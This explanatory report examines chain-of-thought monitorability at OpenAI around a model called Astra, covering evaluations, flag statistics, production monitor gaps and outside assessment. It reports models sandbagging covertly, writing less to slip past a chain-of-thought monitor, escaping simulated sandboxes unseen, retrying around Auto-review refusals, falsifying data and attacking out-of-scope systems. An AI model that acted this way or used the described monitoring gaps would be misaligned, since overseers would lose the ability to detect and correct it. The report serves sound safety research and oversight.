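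AISI put Astra's time horizon at 30.9 minutes, more than eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes. It cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks without reasoning than earlier models. It has no plans to let users turn Astra's reasoning off completely.

The result weakens the argument that a model has to think out loud on difficult tasks. A transformer still has to write something down when a task needs a long enough sequence of dependent steps, but Astra can do much more before it reaches that point. The time horizon for mathematics doesn't translate directly into one for misbehaviour, because planning how to steal a file, unlike solving an equation, may require several rounds of looking at a system and reacting to it. Still, more kinds of misbehaviour may now be simple enough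 for Astra to carry out without writing a plan first.

AISI also found that it could generally understand Astra's raw chains of thought, but they were more compressed than those of Sol or GPT-5.5 and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. Some of these phrases would probably make sense to someone who knew the context. AISI had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became harder to read in the later steps of a long task, where readability matters most for monitoring coding agents.

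The summaries that OpenAI gives customers in place of raw chains were also often unavailable during AISI's tests, with up to 80% missing in long cybersecurity simulations. A customer monitoring Astra through its summaries would then have little of its reasoning to read, even if the raw chains were readable.

AISI didn't test whether Astra actually evades monitors and drew no conclusion about its overall monitorability. AISI had limited time and could not complete tests of Astra working as an agent.

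### Recurrent depth and its critics

Two days before Astra's release, a leak about its design had started a public argument about monitoring. The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the technique works and what its critics feared.

In an ordinary transformer, information passes once through each layer before the model writes a token. In a looped transformer, it passes through one block of layers several times. The output of the block goes straight back in as a list of numbers, so the model does more work before it has to write anything. If the model has *L* layers and runs a block of *k* of them *r* times, the number of layers that information passes through for each token is

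*L* + (*r* − 1) × *k*

For example, a model with 60 layers that runs a block of 20 layers four times has 60 + 3 × 20 = 120 steps of computation for each token, so it can carry out a longer sequence of dependent steps without using its chain of thought. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hadn't disclosed Astra's design.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed measuring this as "opaque serial depth", and Redwood Research has worked out a version that companies could use. The measure is meant as a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words. Greater depth makes such thinking possible but doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do it.

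Looping is attractive because it is efficient. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A model that doesn't write out all of its reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy by training on its outputs.

Some critics thought OpenAI had broken an important norm. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, argued that the company was about to cross a safety red line, and that better monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a similar charge but said it depended on the leak being accurate. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the technique potentially reckless, noting that investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to reconstruct the incident.

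Others worried less about Astra than about the precedent it set. If OpenAI used a little recurrence without obvious harm, its competitors might use more, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, asked the company to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. He accepted that monitoring might become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 position paper on monitorability, in which Korbak and colleagues asked frontier developers to consider how their development decisions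 affect monitorability.

Pachocki's reply addresses the criticism of Astra better than the concern about precedent. A company that keeps its own use of recurrence modest can't ensure that others will do the same. Outsiders also couldn't judge how modest OpenAI's use was, because they didn't know the number of loops or the size of the block.

### OpenAI's account of the causes

In the card, OpenAI considers three possible causes of Astra's greater control over its chain. It is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct grading pressure on the chains, and quite confident that changes to the architecture do not explain the difference. It also found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models. In the March study, controllability had fallen with more reinforcement learning.

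OpenAI's assurance about grading is more credible than it would have been a year earlier, because the company had since built a system to detect accidental grading. But the assurance covers only significant, direct pressure. Rewards on answers and training on the outputs of earlier models can also affect chains of thought. OpenAI published an upper limit on the share of samples that graders had seen for the models affected by the accidents it disclosed in May, but it gives no such figure for Astra.

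The statement about architecture concerns only Astra's control over its chain. It doesn't rule out that recurrent depth helped Astra solve problems without a chain, as critics of the technique would expect. OpenAI found that the two abilities rose together, but the correlation doesn't show whether one caused the other or both had a common cause.

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) gave a broader explanation in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on CoT monitoring was "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages that OpenAI has to supervise. They are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, also makes them much more capable without any written reasoning.

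### The November study

In a study OpenAI published on November 10, Wang, Low and colleagues examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models affect monitorability. They measured it indirectly, using no-CoT capability and CoT controllability.

| | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining | Improves reasoning without a chain |
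| Some changes to architecture | Improve reasoning without a chain |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain |
| Data written by models | Can increase control over the chain |

The study measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next)

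If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 in one case and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity might come with more silent reasoning because many documents contain a problem followed by its answer, without the working. To predict the answer well, a model has to do at least some of that working internally.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that models with lower perplexity do better without a chain. The post argues that all the leading companies should publish how the two are related in their models, as OpenAI has. The evidence is correlational, but the connection would be hard to avoid if it is causal, because reducing perplexity is the purpose of pretraining.

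The November findings suggest that both sides of the September argument were partly right. Monitoring can become harder without any change of architecture, as Pachocki argued, but the critics were also right that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. The summary of the study doesn't include a breakdown of how much of Astra's improvement came from architectural changes and how much from other causes.

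One way to find out would be to train two models to the same perplexity, only one of them with recurrent depth, and compare their capability without a chain of thought (no-CoT capability). Redwood Research has suggested comparing gains instead. Suppose a 10-point gain in general capability usually comes with a 6-point gain in no-CoT capability. A new design that gained 10 points in general capability and 12 in no-CoT capability would be improving unwritten reasoning by an unusually large amount.

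The study also shows that a company could fully follow OpenAI's advice against training on chains of thought and still lose monitorability through better pretraining. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that together they indicate more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

### Fewer flags or less misbehaviour

Less informative chains of thought make it harder to tell whether a model's behaviour has improved. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, which included 54,218 tasks, the monitor raised 73 flags for severe misbehaviour with GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 with Astra, a fall of 53%. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour in this simulation by reading the chain of thought, so a less informative chain could have lowered the count.

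If the monitor's precision was the same for both models, the true rates compare as follows:

Astra's true rate ÷ Sol's true rate = (34 ÷ 73) ÷ (recall on Astra ÷ recall on Sol)

| Recall on Astra as a share of recall on Sol | Astra's true rate as a share of Sol's |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 60% | 78% |
| 47% | about 100% |
| 30% | 155% |

If recall on Astra was 47% of recall on Sol, the two models misbehaved equally often. For instance, a monitor that caught 90% of Sol's severe cases and 42% of Astra's would have missed about 8 of Sol's and 47 of Astra's. Counting both caught and missed cases, each model would have had 81.

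The counts are small, so the size of the fall is uncertain. A fall from 73 flags to 34 is unlikely to be due to chance, but if the flags are independent events, the underlying flag rate could have fallen by anywhere from about 30% to 69%. If it fell by 30%, recall on Astra would only have to be 70% of recall on Sol to account for the fall.

The main reply is that severe misbehaviour usually shows in a model's actions. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without reading the chain. Its examples of severe cases include deleting cloud data without approval and uploading sensitive files to services it hasn't approved. In one flagged case, Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. These actions leave a record of commands, which the monitor could see along with the chain. Shorter chains alone are therefore unlikely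 to have halved recall on severe cases.

The reply is weaker for milder misbehaviour, such as expressing more confidence than the model has. The share of tasks flagged for such misbehaviour fell from 19.46% to 13.62%. A monitor often needs the chain of thought to detect it, and a drop in the monitor's recall to 70% of its former level would explain the whole fall.

Neither model received a flag at OpenAI's highest severity level, which covers only actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The absence of such flags is weaker evidence than the fall in other severe flags, because a monitor may need the chain of thought to recognise that an action is part of a plan.

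Tests that score actions directly also suggest that Astra behaves better than Sol. In simulated workplaces, when the models had no extra instructions about when to ask for confirmation, 18.8% of Sol's attempts and 3.4% of Astra's led to a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 attempts and Astra in 17 of 10,000.

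Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. At one of its highest reasoning settings, it wrote about being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo also had little time with the model, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour did not provide substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra showed such awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI left those tasks out, severe flags were still about 57% less common for Astra than for Sol. That check relies on the chain of thought, so it can't remove cases in which a model suspects a test without writing it down.

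AISI found that Astra could still misbehave seriously in simulated cybersecurity challenges, sometimes attacking outside software projects that were not part of the task. It did so in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a set of attempts chosen as more likely to produce this behaviour, Astra always considered in its chain of thought what was in scope. So the chains still contained useful evidence, at least on long tasks that required a lot of planning.

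### Deliberate underperformance

OpenAI warned in the Astra card that actions alone aren't enough to reliably distinguish sandbagging, such as deliberately underperforming in AI safety research, from honest failure. After tests in which it told Astra to sandbag, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried to sandbag covertly.

AISI placed Astra in a simulated AI company and tested whether it would sabotage AI safety research without being told to. AISI found no sabotage and very few refusals to help. This is some evidence that Astra isn't inclined to undermine such research, but AISI cautioned that its tests covered only a small range of undesired behaviour and that models may act differently outside a simulation. Quiet underperformance is also harder to recognise than most other kinds of sabotage, for the reason OpenAI gave.

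### The wider trend

In December 2026, AISI published a broader study of the models it had tested before release. The study covers models from more than one company, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

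According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI put Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for any model it had tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their chains of thought when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

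AISI also tested whether models could escape simulated sandboxes without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. Recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones, though the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. The result is a reason to be cautious about relying on actions when chains of thought become less informative, even though Astra scored well with an action-only monitor in OpenAI's ordinary tests.

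In most of these tests, models were explicitly told to escape or to leave something out, so the results don't show how often models do this in real use. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes oversight as increasingly important because developers still can't guarantee that their models will behave as intended.

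### The limit OpenAI has set

OpenAI says it will not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It also warns that if later models become harder to monitor at a similar rate, it will probably soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI is trying to understand why controllability increased so that it can reverse the change in future training. It is also looking into monitors that read activations and into training that encourages informative chains of thought without teaching models to hide things.

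One possible method is to reward chains for being informative about the output, as Anwar and colleagues proposed. They tested this training on a model whose chains had become less monitorable through compression, a problem similar to Astra's short chains, and monitorability improved. The training might make Astra tend to write its reasoning down again, but it could still reason without writing, so a later change in training could undo the improvement.

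The card does not specify what OpenAI will measure to decide whether a model has crossed the limit, or what score would be too low. The result could depend on the measure, because Astra is easier to monitor than Sol from its actions, harder from its chains of thought, and much better at controlling those chains. A limit based on long chains would be easier to meet than one based on the chains Astra writes at medium effort. An average could also stay above the limit while the score for one dangerous kind of behaviour fell close to zero.

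OpenAI also does not say what it would do if a model crossed the limit. It could delay a release, restrict the model's use inside the company or stop training similar models. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", but he gave no threshold either.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes what a more specific policy might contain. A company would state which architectures it considers risky for monitoring, what evidence it would need before accepting one, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Outside experts would check its results and run their own tests, perhaps every six months.

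The proposal covers unreleased models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This would let outsiders raise concerns before a company had built a product around a new design, but it would also require companies to share some of their intellectual property. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice already requires part of this reporting, since developers who sign it must send their monitorability findings to the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI in the EU.

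The exception in OpenAI's commitment could matter as much as the limit itself. OpenAI can accept a less monitorable model if it decides it has a good new way to demonstrate alignment. That would be reasonable if the new evidence were strong, but the card doesn't say how strong it must be or who would judge it.

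## Is this the one oversight method that reached production?

Between September 2024 and September 2026, OpenAI went from trying out a monitor on synthetic prompts to running one that can stop a customer's agent. Researchers had proposed other ways of overseeing advanced AI systems years earlier, but there is much less public evidence that developers have used them on released models. Whether CoT monitoring is the only method to have reached production depends on what counts as "production" and as "oversight".

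### Four senses of production

| Model | What the monitor read | Whose conversations | Monitor | What followed a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1 (2024) | Chain of thought and answer | Nobody's (synthetic prompts) | GPT-4o | OpenAI sorted the flags into categories |
| o3 and GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 (2025) | Chain of thought | Samples of user traffic, or conversations representative of it | Not disclosed | OpenAI published rates and chose problems to fix |
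| Internal coding agents (March 2026) | Everything the agent saw and did, including its chain | Employees' | Mainly GPT-5.4 Thinking | People reviewed the more serious cases |
| Long-running internal model (July 2026) | The whole session, while in progress | Employees' | Not disclosed | The monitor could pause the session and alert the user |
| Astra inside OpenAI (August 2026) | Activations, then actions and available reasoning | Employees', plus training and evaluation runs | Several stages, models not named | The system alerted staff, who could stop the work |
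| Astra outside OpenAI (September 2026) | Chain of thought, actions, inputs and outputs | Customers' | Not disclosed | The system can pause or end the conversation |

OpenAI ran the o1 monitor as part of its testing before release and never used it on users' conversations.

In 2025, OpenAI sampled user traffic instead. Sampling is a good way to measure how common a problem is, but it protects very few users. With a random sample of 100,000 responses from a billion, a company could measure a 2% deception rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but the monitor would check only about one in ten thousand of the deceptive responses.

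OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 that it continuously monitors its internal agents. This monitoring covers nearly every session, so a flag can lead to action on the flagged session. For Astra, the internal system ranks problems by urgency and pages the security team about the most urgent.

Since September, OpenAI has also continuously monitored customers' use of Astra. According to the system card, the monitor runs alongside the agent without holding up each step. If it finds a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to resume, with the monitor still running. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams.

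The monitoring has gaps. Some requests from developers' software carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor checks each request but can't link them into a session or pause it. OpenAI doesn't run the monitor on its Chat Completions interface for developers, because Astra can't reason and use tools there at the same time. This exception may conflict with the card's summary, which describes monitoring of all external use that involves tools. If Astra can use tools there without reasoning, the monitor doesn't cover those actions. OpenAI also acknowledges that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or react only after the harm has occurred.

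Only the continuous systems are in production in the ordinary sense, meaning that they run as safeguards while people use the model. The one that covers customers is very new.

### What counts as scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, because there is too much of it or because it is too difficult. Most proposals give the human supervisor help from other AI systems. The best known are all older than o1:

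- **Debate.** Two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, who may know less than either of them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.
- **Recursive reward modelling.** People train models to help them evaluate work, then use those evaluations to train more capable models, which help with harder evaluations in turn.
- **Critique models.** A model points out flaws in another model's work so that a person can grade it more accurately.
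- **Weak-to-strong training.** A strong model learns from the judgments of a weaker one. The hope is that it will pick up what its supervisor was trying to teach without copying the supervisor's mistakes.

OpenAI's system cards do not confirm that it has used debate, recursive reward modelling or weak-to-strong training on a released model. Critique models have come closer to confirmed use. In 2024, OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looked for bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and said it was starting to bring such models into the process people use to grade answers. OpenAI was stating its intent and did not report using them for a particular model. Codex now includes a critique model that reviews code changes and points out errors, though this does not show what role critiques play in training.

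CoT monitoring fits the definition of scalable oversight, because a monitor can read far more text than people could, and a chain of thought can reveal an intention that the finished work does not. OpenAI's Astra card describes it as a possible "useful component of scalable oversight". It fits less neatly than the other proposals, because they are mostly ways to produce better judgments for training, while a CoT monitor mainly detects misbehaviour. OpenAI advises against using the monitor's verdicts on the chain as a reward.

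### The case for CoT monitoring

The best argument for calling CoT monitoring the one oversight method that reached production is that OpenAI uses it on very capable models doing real work. Debate experiments normally use questions with known answers, so that researchers can tell whether the judge was right. OpenAI's internal monitor has monitored agents with access to the company's own code and systems, and it found agents getting around restrictions that nobody had planted as a test.

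The overseer has also sometimes been weaker than the model it was monitoring, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for. GPT-4o monitored o1, and in the 2025 coding experiment it caught most of a reasoning model's cheating.

OpenAI has also built an unusually long public record over two years and many releases, including flag rates, comparisons with action-only monitors and results that reflect badly on its own models. After Astra's release, Tomek Korbak, then an OpenAI safety researcher, called monitorability a core part of the company's strategy against misalignment that "has no good substitute now", according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI.

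The evidence for weaker models overseeing stronger ones is better in tests than in production. OpenAI's main internal monitor in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking, may have been monitoring agents that ran on the same model. OpenAI hasn't named the model that monitors Astra's customers. If that model is roughly as capable as Astra, the system shows that models can monitor equally capable models at scale. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether people could rely on weaker models to monitor much stronger ones.

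### The case against

OpenAI used models to supervise other models before it had any chains of thought to monitor. For GPT-4, released in 2023, it used rule-based rewards. A language model checked each response against short written rules, such as that a refusal should not judge the user, and the result became part of the reward. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for the o-series, also has a model grade responses against written policies.

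Both methods affect what the released model does in every conversation, whereas a CoT monitor does not change the model. Someone who sees oversight mainly as a way to correct a model's behaviour could reasonably say that these graders reached production first and do more.

The objection to counting these graders as scalable oversight is that they mostly save labour. A person can usually tell whether a refusal is judgmental or an answer breaks a written policy, and the grader makes it practical to check this millions of times. Scalable oversight is also supposed to help with work that people couldn't judge even if they had the time. But the same objection applies to much CoT monitoring. A person reading the brownie conversation could have seen that o1-preview was proposing plausible links, and the monitor helped by finding that conversation among about 100,000 others.

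Codex has another kind of overseer, called Auto-review. When an agent tries to run certain commands outside its sandbox, a second model checks whether they are safe. It blocks any it judges unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar. Auto-review acts before the command runs, whereas the misalignment monitor may react too late.

Auto-review also depends on the agent accepting its decisions. OpenAI tested this by starting agents just after Auto-review had refused them. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of attempts, usually by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of cases it exploited gaps left by a poor configuration of Auto-review. Astra never tried to get around the refusal. OpenAI built the test after Astra finished training, so Astra can't have learned this particular test, though it may have learned to respect refusals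 in general.

Monitors that read activations are also in use. For Astra, and earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI uses classifiers that look for activation patterns suggesting the model is about to produce dangerous content. If they find one, the system stops sending text to the user while another check decides whether the content is harmful. These classifiers look for misuse by customers, but OpenAI also uses activation probes as the first stage of its internal misalignment monitoring. Anthropic also monitors its models' activations, although its interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that such tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

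### How much the chain contributes

Since OpenAI's production monitor for Astra is a full-context monitor, its successes don't necessarily come from reading the chain of thought. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, and in some runs also mentioned that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. The CoT-only monitor caught every successful attack in the runs that didn't mention a monitor. When Astra was told about the monitor, it wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer, even though nobody had told Astra to evade it. Some successful attacks had no chain of thought at all. The full-context monitor still caught all of them, because the actions were so incriminating.

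Sandbagging, by contrast, is hard to recognise from actions alone. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on programming tasks and hide it, then ran the first layer of its production monitor on the results. That layer caught 2.1% of the sandbagging, and less than half even when Astra was not told to hide anything.

So the production system can catch conspicuous attacks without the chain, and the chain may not be informative enough to expose quiet underperformance when the model has reason to control it. The chain helps most with misbehaviour between these extremes, where the actions are ambiguous and the model writes down why it is taking them. Such misbehaviour is probably common in ordinary coding work, since OpenAI has found its agents to be overeager far more often than secretive. In both tests, Astra was instructed to misbehave, so the results show what it can do but not how often it would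 choose to do it.

On balance, CoT monitoring is not the only way that models supervise models in production, and it wasn't in 2024 either. It is more defensible to say that reading chains of thought is the only method OpenAI has documented across a long series of models for finding out what a model intends while it does real work. Even that claim has weakened since August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that it uses detectors that read Astra's activations to select sessions for closer review.

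### Why OpenAI adopted it

OpenAI trained its reasoning models to write chains of thought because doing so improved their answers. It could then read the text without extra work. In the o1 card, OpenAI wrote that it had "long been excited" about monitoring what its models were thinking, and that chains of thought were "far more legible by default" than activations. Its first monitor was one of its existing models with a new prompt.

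The rival proposals are harder to put into production than chain-of-thought monitoring. To use debate, a company would have to train models to argue well and then show that the judge usually reaches the truth. Recursive reward modelling needs a succession of helper models. Weak-to-strong training changes how the main model learns, so if it goes wrong, the product gets worse.

Process supervision shows how much this matters. A grader rewards the individual steps of a model's reasoning as well as, or instead of, its final answer. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI all published work on it between 2022 and 2023, partly because it seemed safer. In a forum discussion of the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, one commenter argued that process supervision went out of fashion mainly because training on outcomes worked better. Monitoring didn't have to compete with outcome training, because OpenAI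 could train its models on outcomes, as it wanted to do anyway, and read the chains afterwards.

A company can also add a monitor to a finished model, change the monitor's instructions the same day, and remove it if it raises too many false alarms, all without retraining the model. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so users don't have to wait for it.

The main direct cost of monitoring is computing power. OpenAI says in the Astra card that it extended monitoring to customers "with significant compute cost", and it has said that monitoring internal use takes about a fifth as much compute as the monitored work. Unlike training costs, which come mostly before release, this cost grows as people use the model more. A company under financial pressure could save money by monitoring less, and customers might not notice.

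Keeping chains readable also has an indirect drawback, which was easier to overlook in 2024. A developer may have to give up rewards that would improve behaviour in the short run, or avoid a more efficient architecture. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommends in its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers prefer architectures that need a chain for long reasoning. It also suggests they might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its chain much harder to read.

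The brief begins each of its main recommendations on training and architecture with "all else equal" and allows other considerations to override them. It gives process supervision as an example, since future research might show that training the chain is worth the loss of monitorability. The guidance is too flexible for readers to identify a breach, but it shows that the members saw preserving chains as a choice with drawbacks.

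The adoption argument also helps explain why the method is fragile. Nobody designed chains of thought as a safety measure, so developers can make them less useful for monitoring without meaning to, for example by improving pretraining. OpenAI is now considering replacements that would take more deliberate work, including activation monitoring and "confessions", in which a model reports its own violations. If OpenAI comes to rely on those, monitoring will lose much of the cost advantage that got it into production.

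### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers can reproduce some of OpenAI's methods but few of its results. Guan and colleagues released most of their monitorability datasets, so anyone can run them on a model with readable chains of thought, such as gpt-oss. But a researcher would need Astra's raw chains to check any of its published scores.

The Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend publishing those chains because public exposure could push developers to sanitise them. In its brief, the Forum asks developers to report monitorability scores in their model cards "as appropriate" once standard tests exist. This protects the chains from that pressure, but it leaves the public relying on developers' own measurements.

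Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, try to get around the problem by proposing access for qualified third parties, such as governments and accredited researchers. They also audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They started from the conditions that monitoring depends on. The model must need to write a chain, the chain must be readable and faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and it must do better with the chain than without it. From 21 possible disclosures, they chose one indicator for each condition:

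| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party access to chains, and details of the architecture | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Naturalness (how readable the chain is) | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Detection (how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor) | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Uplift (how much the chain improves monitoring) | Full | Full | Full |

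The full marks for uplift are encouraging because the o1 cards lacked this evidence. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card was the first to report uplift as part of a standard release. But a company can get full marks for disclosing the measurement even if no one outside the company has checked it.

A company can earn a "partial" by testing only one kind of task, by publishing in a research paper instead of a system card, or by sharing summaries instead of raw data. The identical marks therefore don't show that the three companies are equally open. Readers also can't directly compare the underlying numbers, because the companies define and measure legibility and faithfulness differently. Davies and Bearman suggest that a common scale for readability, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), would help. Google DeepMind already reports something close to it.

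Their selection leaves out how much optimization pressure a developer has put on its chains of thought, the disclosure most directly relevant to OpenAI's policy. The reasons they give are that outsiders often can't verify such a statement and that training details are commercially sensitive. OpenAI itself took some time to discover that graders had been reading chains, so an outside auditor with only the finished model would have little chance of finding out.

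Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will make it embarrassing for a company to let monitorability decline. They accept that Astra is evidence against relying on this. OpenAI reported the decline, attracted considerable criticism and released the model anyway. The report still gave critics something specific to criticise.

### Access for testers

A few outside groups get to read raw chains. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the chains. The developers then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The report is better evidence than a company's own account, but readers can't see what the developers held back.

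Access can also vary from one model to the next. Apollo Research could read Astra's chains for two of its three days of testing, but it didn't have access to GPT-5.6 Sol's. To check whether Astra wrote more often about being tested, Apollo therefore had to compare it with the older GPT-5.5. It found a large increase but couldn't tell how much of it had already occurred in Sol. On its page *Scheming research*, Apollo reports that its July assessment of Sol found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. If Apollo lacked Sol's chains then as well, it based that conclusion only on Sol's actions and answers.

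Timing is another limit. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but usually shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a tester can't learn that from the model. Outsiders have examined this at OpenAI at least once, in a METR exercise from October 2026 in which testers tried to defeat the company's internal agent monitoring. Davies and Bearman cite the exercise as an example of work that found weaknesses in coverage.

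In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot that goes further. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

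Apollo's part is more directly about monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Among other things, they will examine whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what Apollo couldn't examine.

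Critics say the pilot falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

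An assessor with raw chains and a copy of the monitor could test its recall on planted cases without interviewing anyone, so the restrictions matter less for that question. But the Hugging Face incident showed that a company can have warnings and fail to respond to them. To find out whether staff act on the alerts, an assessor would need to see the alerts, the messages people sent about them and what happened next.

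Business customers who receive OpenAI's alerts about Astra can compare each one with what the agent did and estimate the monitor's precision on their own work. Some alerts are harder to judge because OpenAI's privacy commitments sometimes prevent it from explaining a pause in detail. To estimate recall, customers would also have to look through the sessions that produced no alert, without seeing Astra's raw chains of thought.
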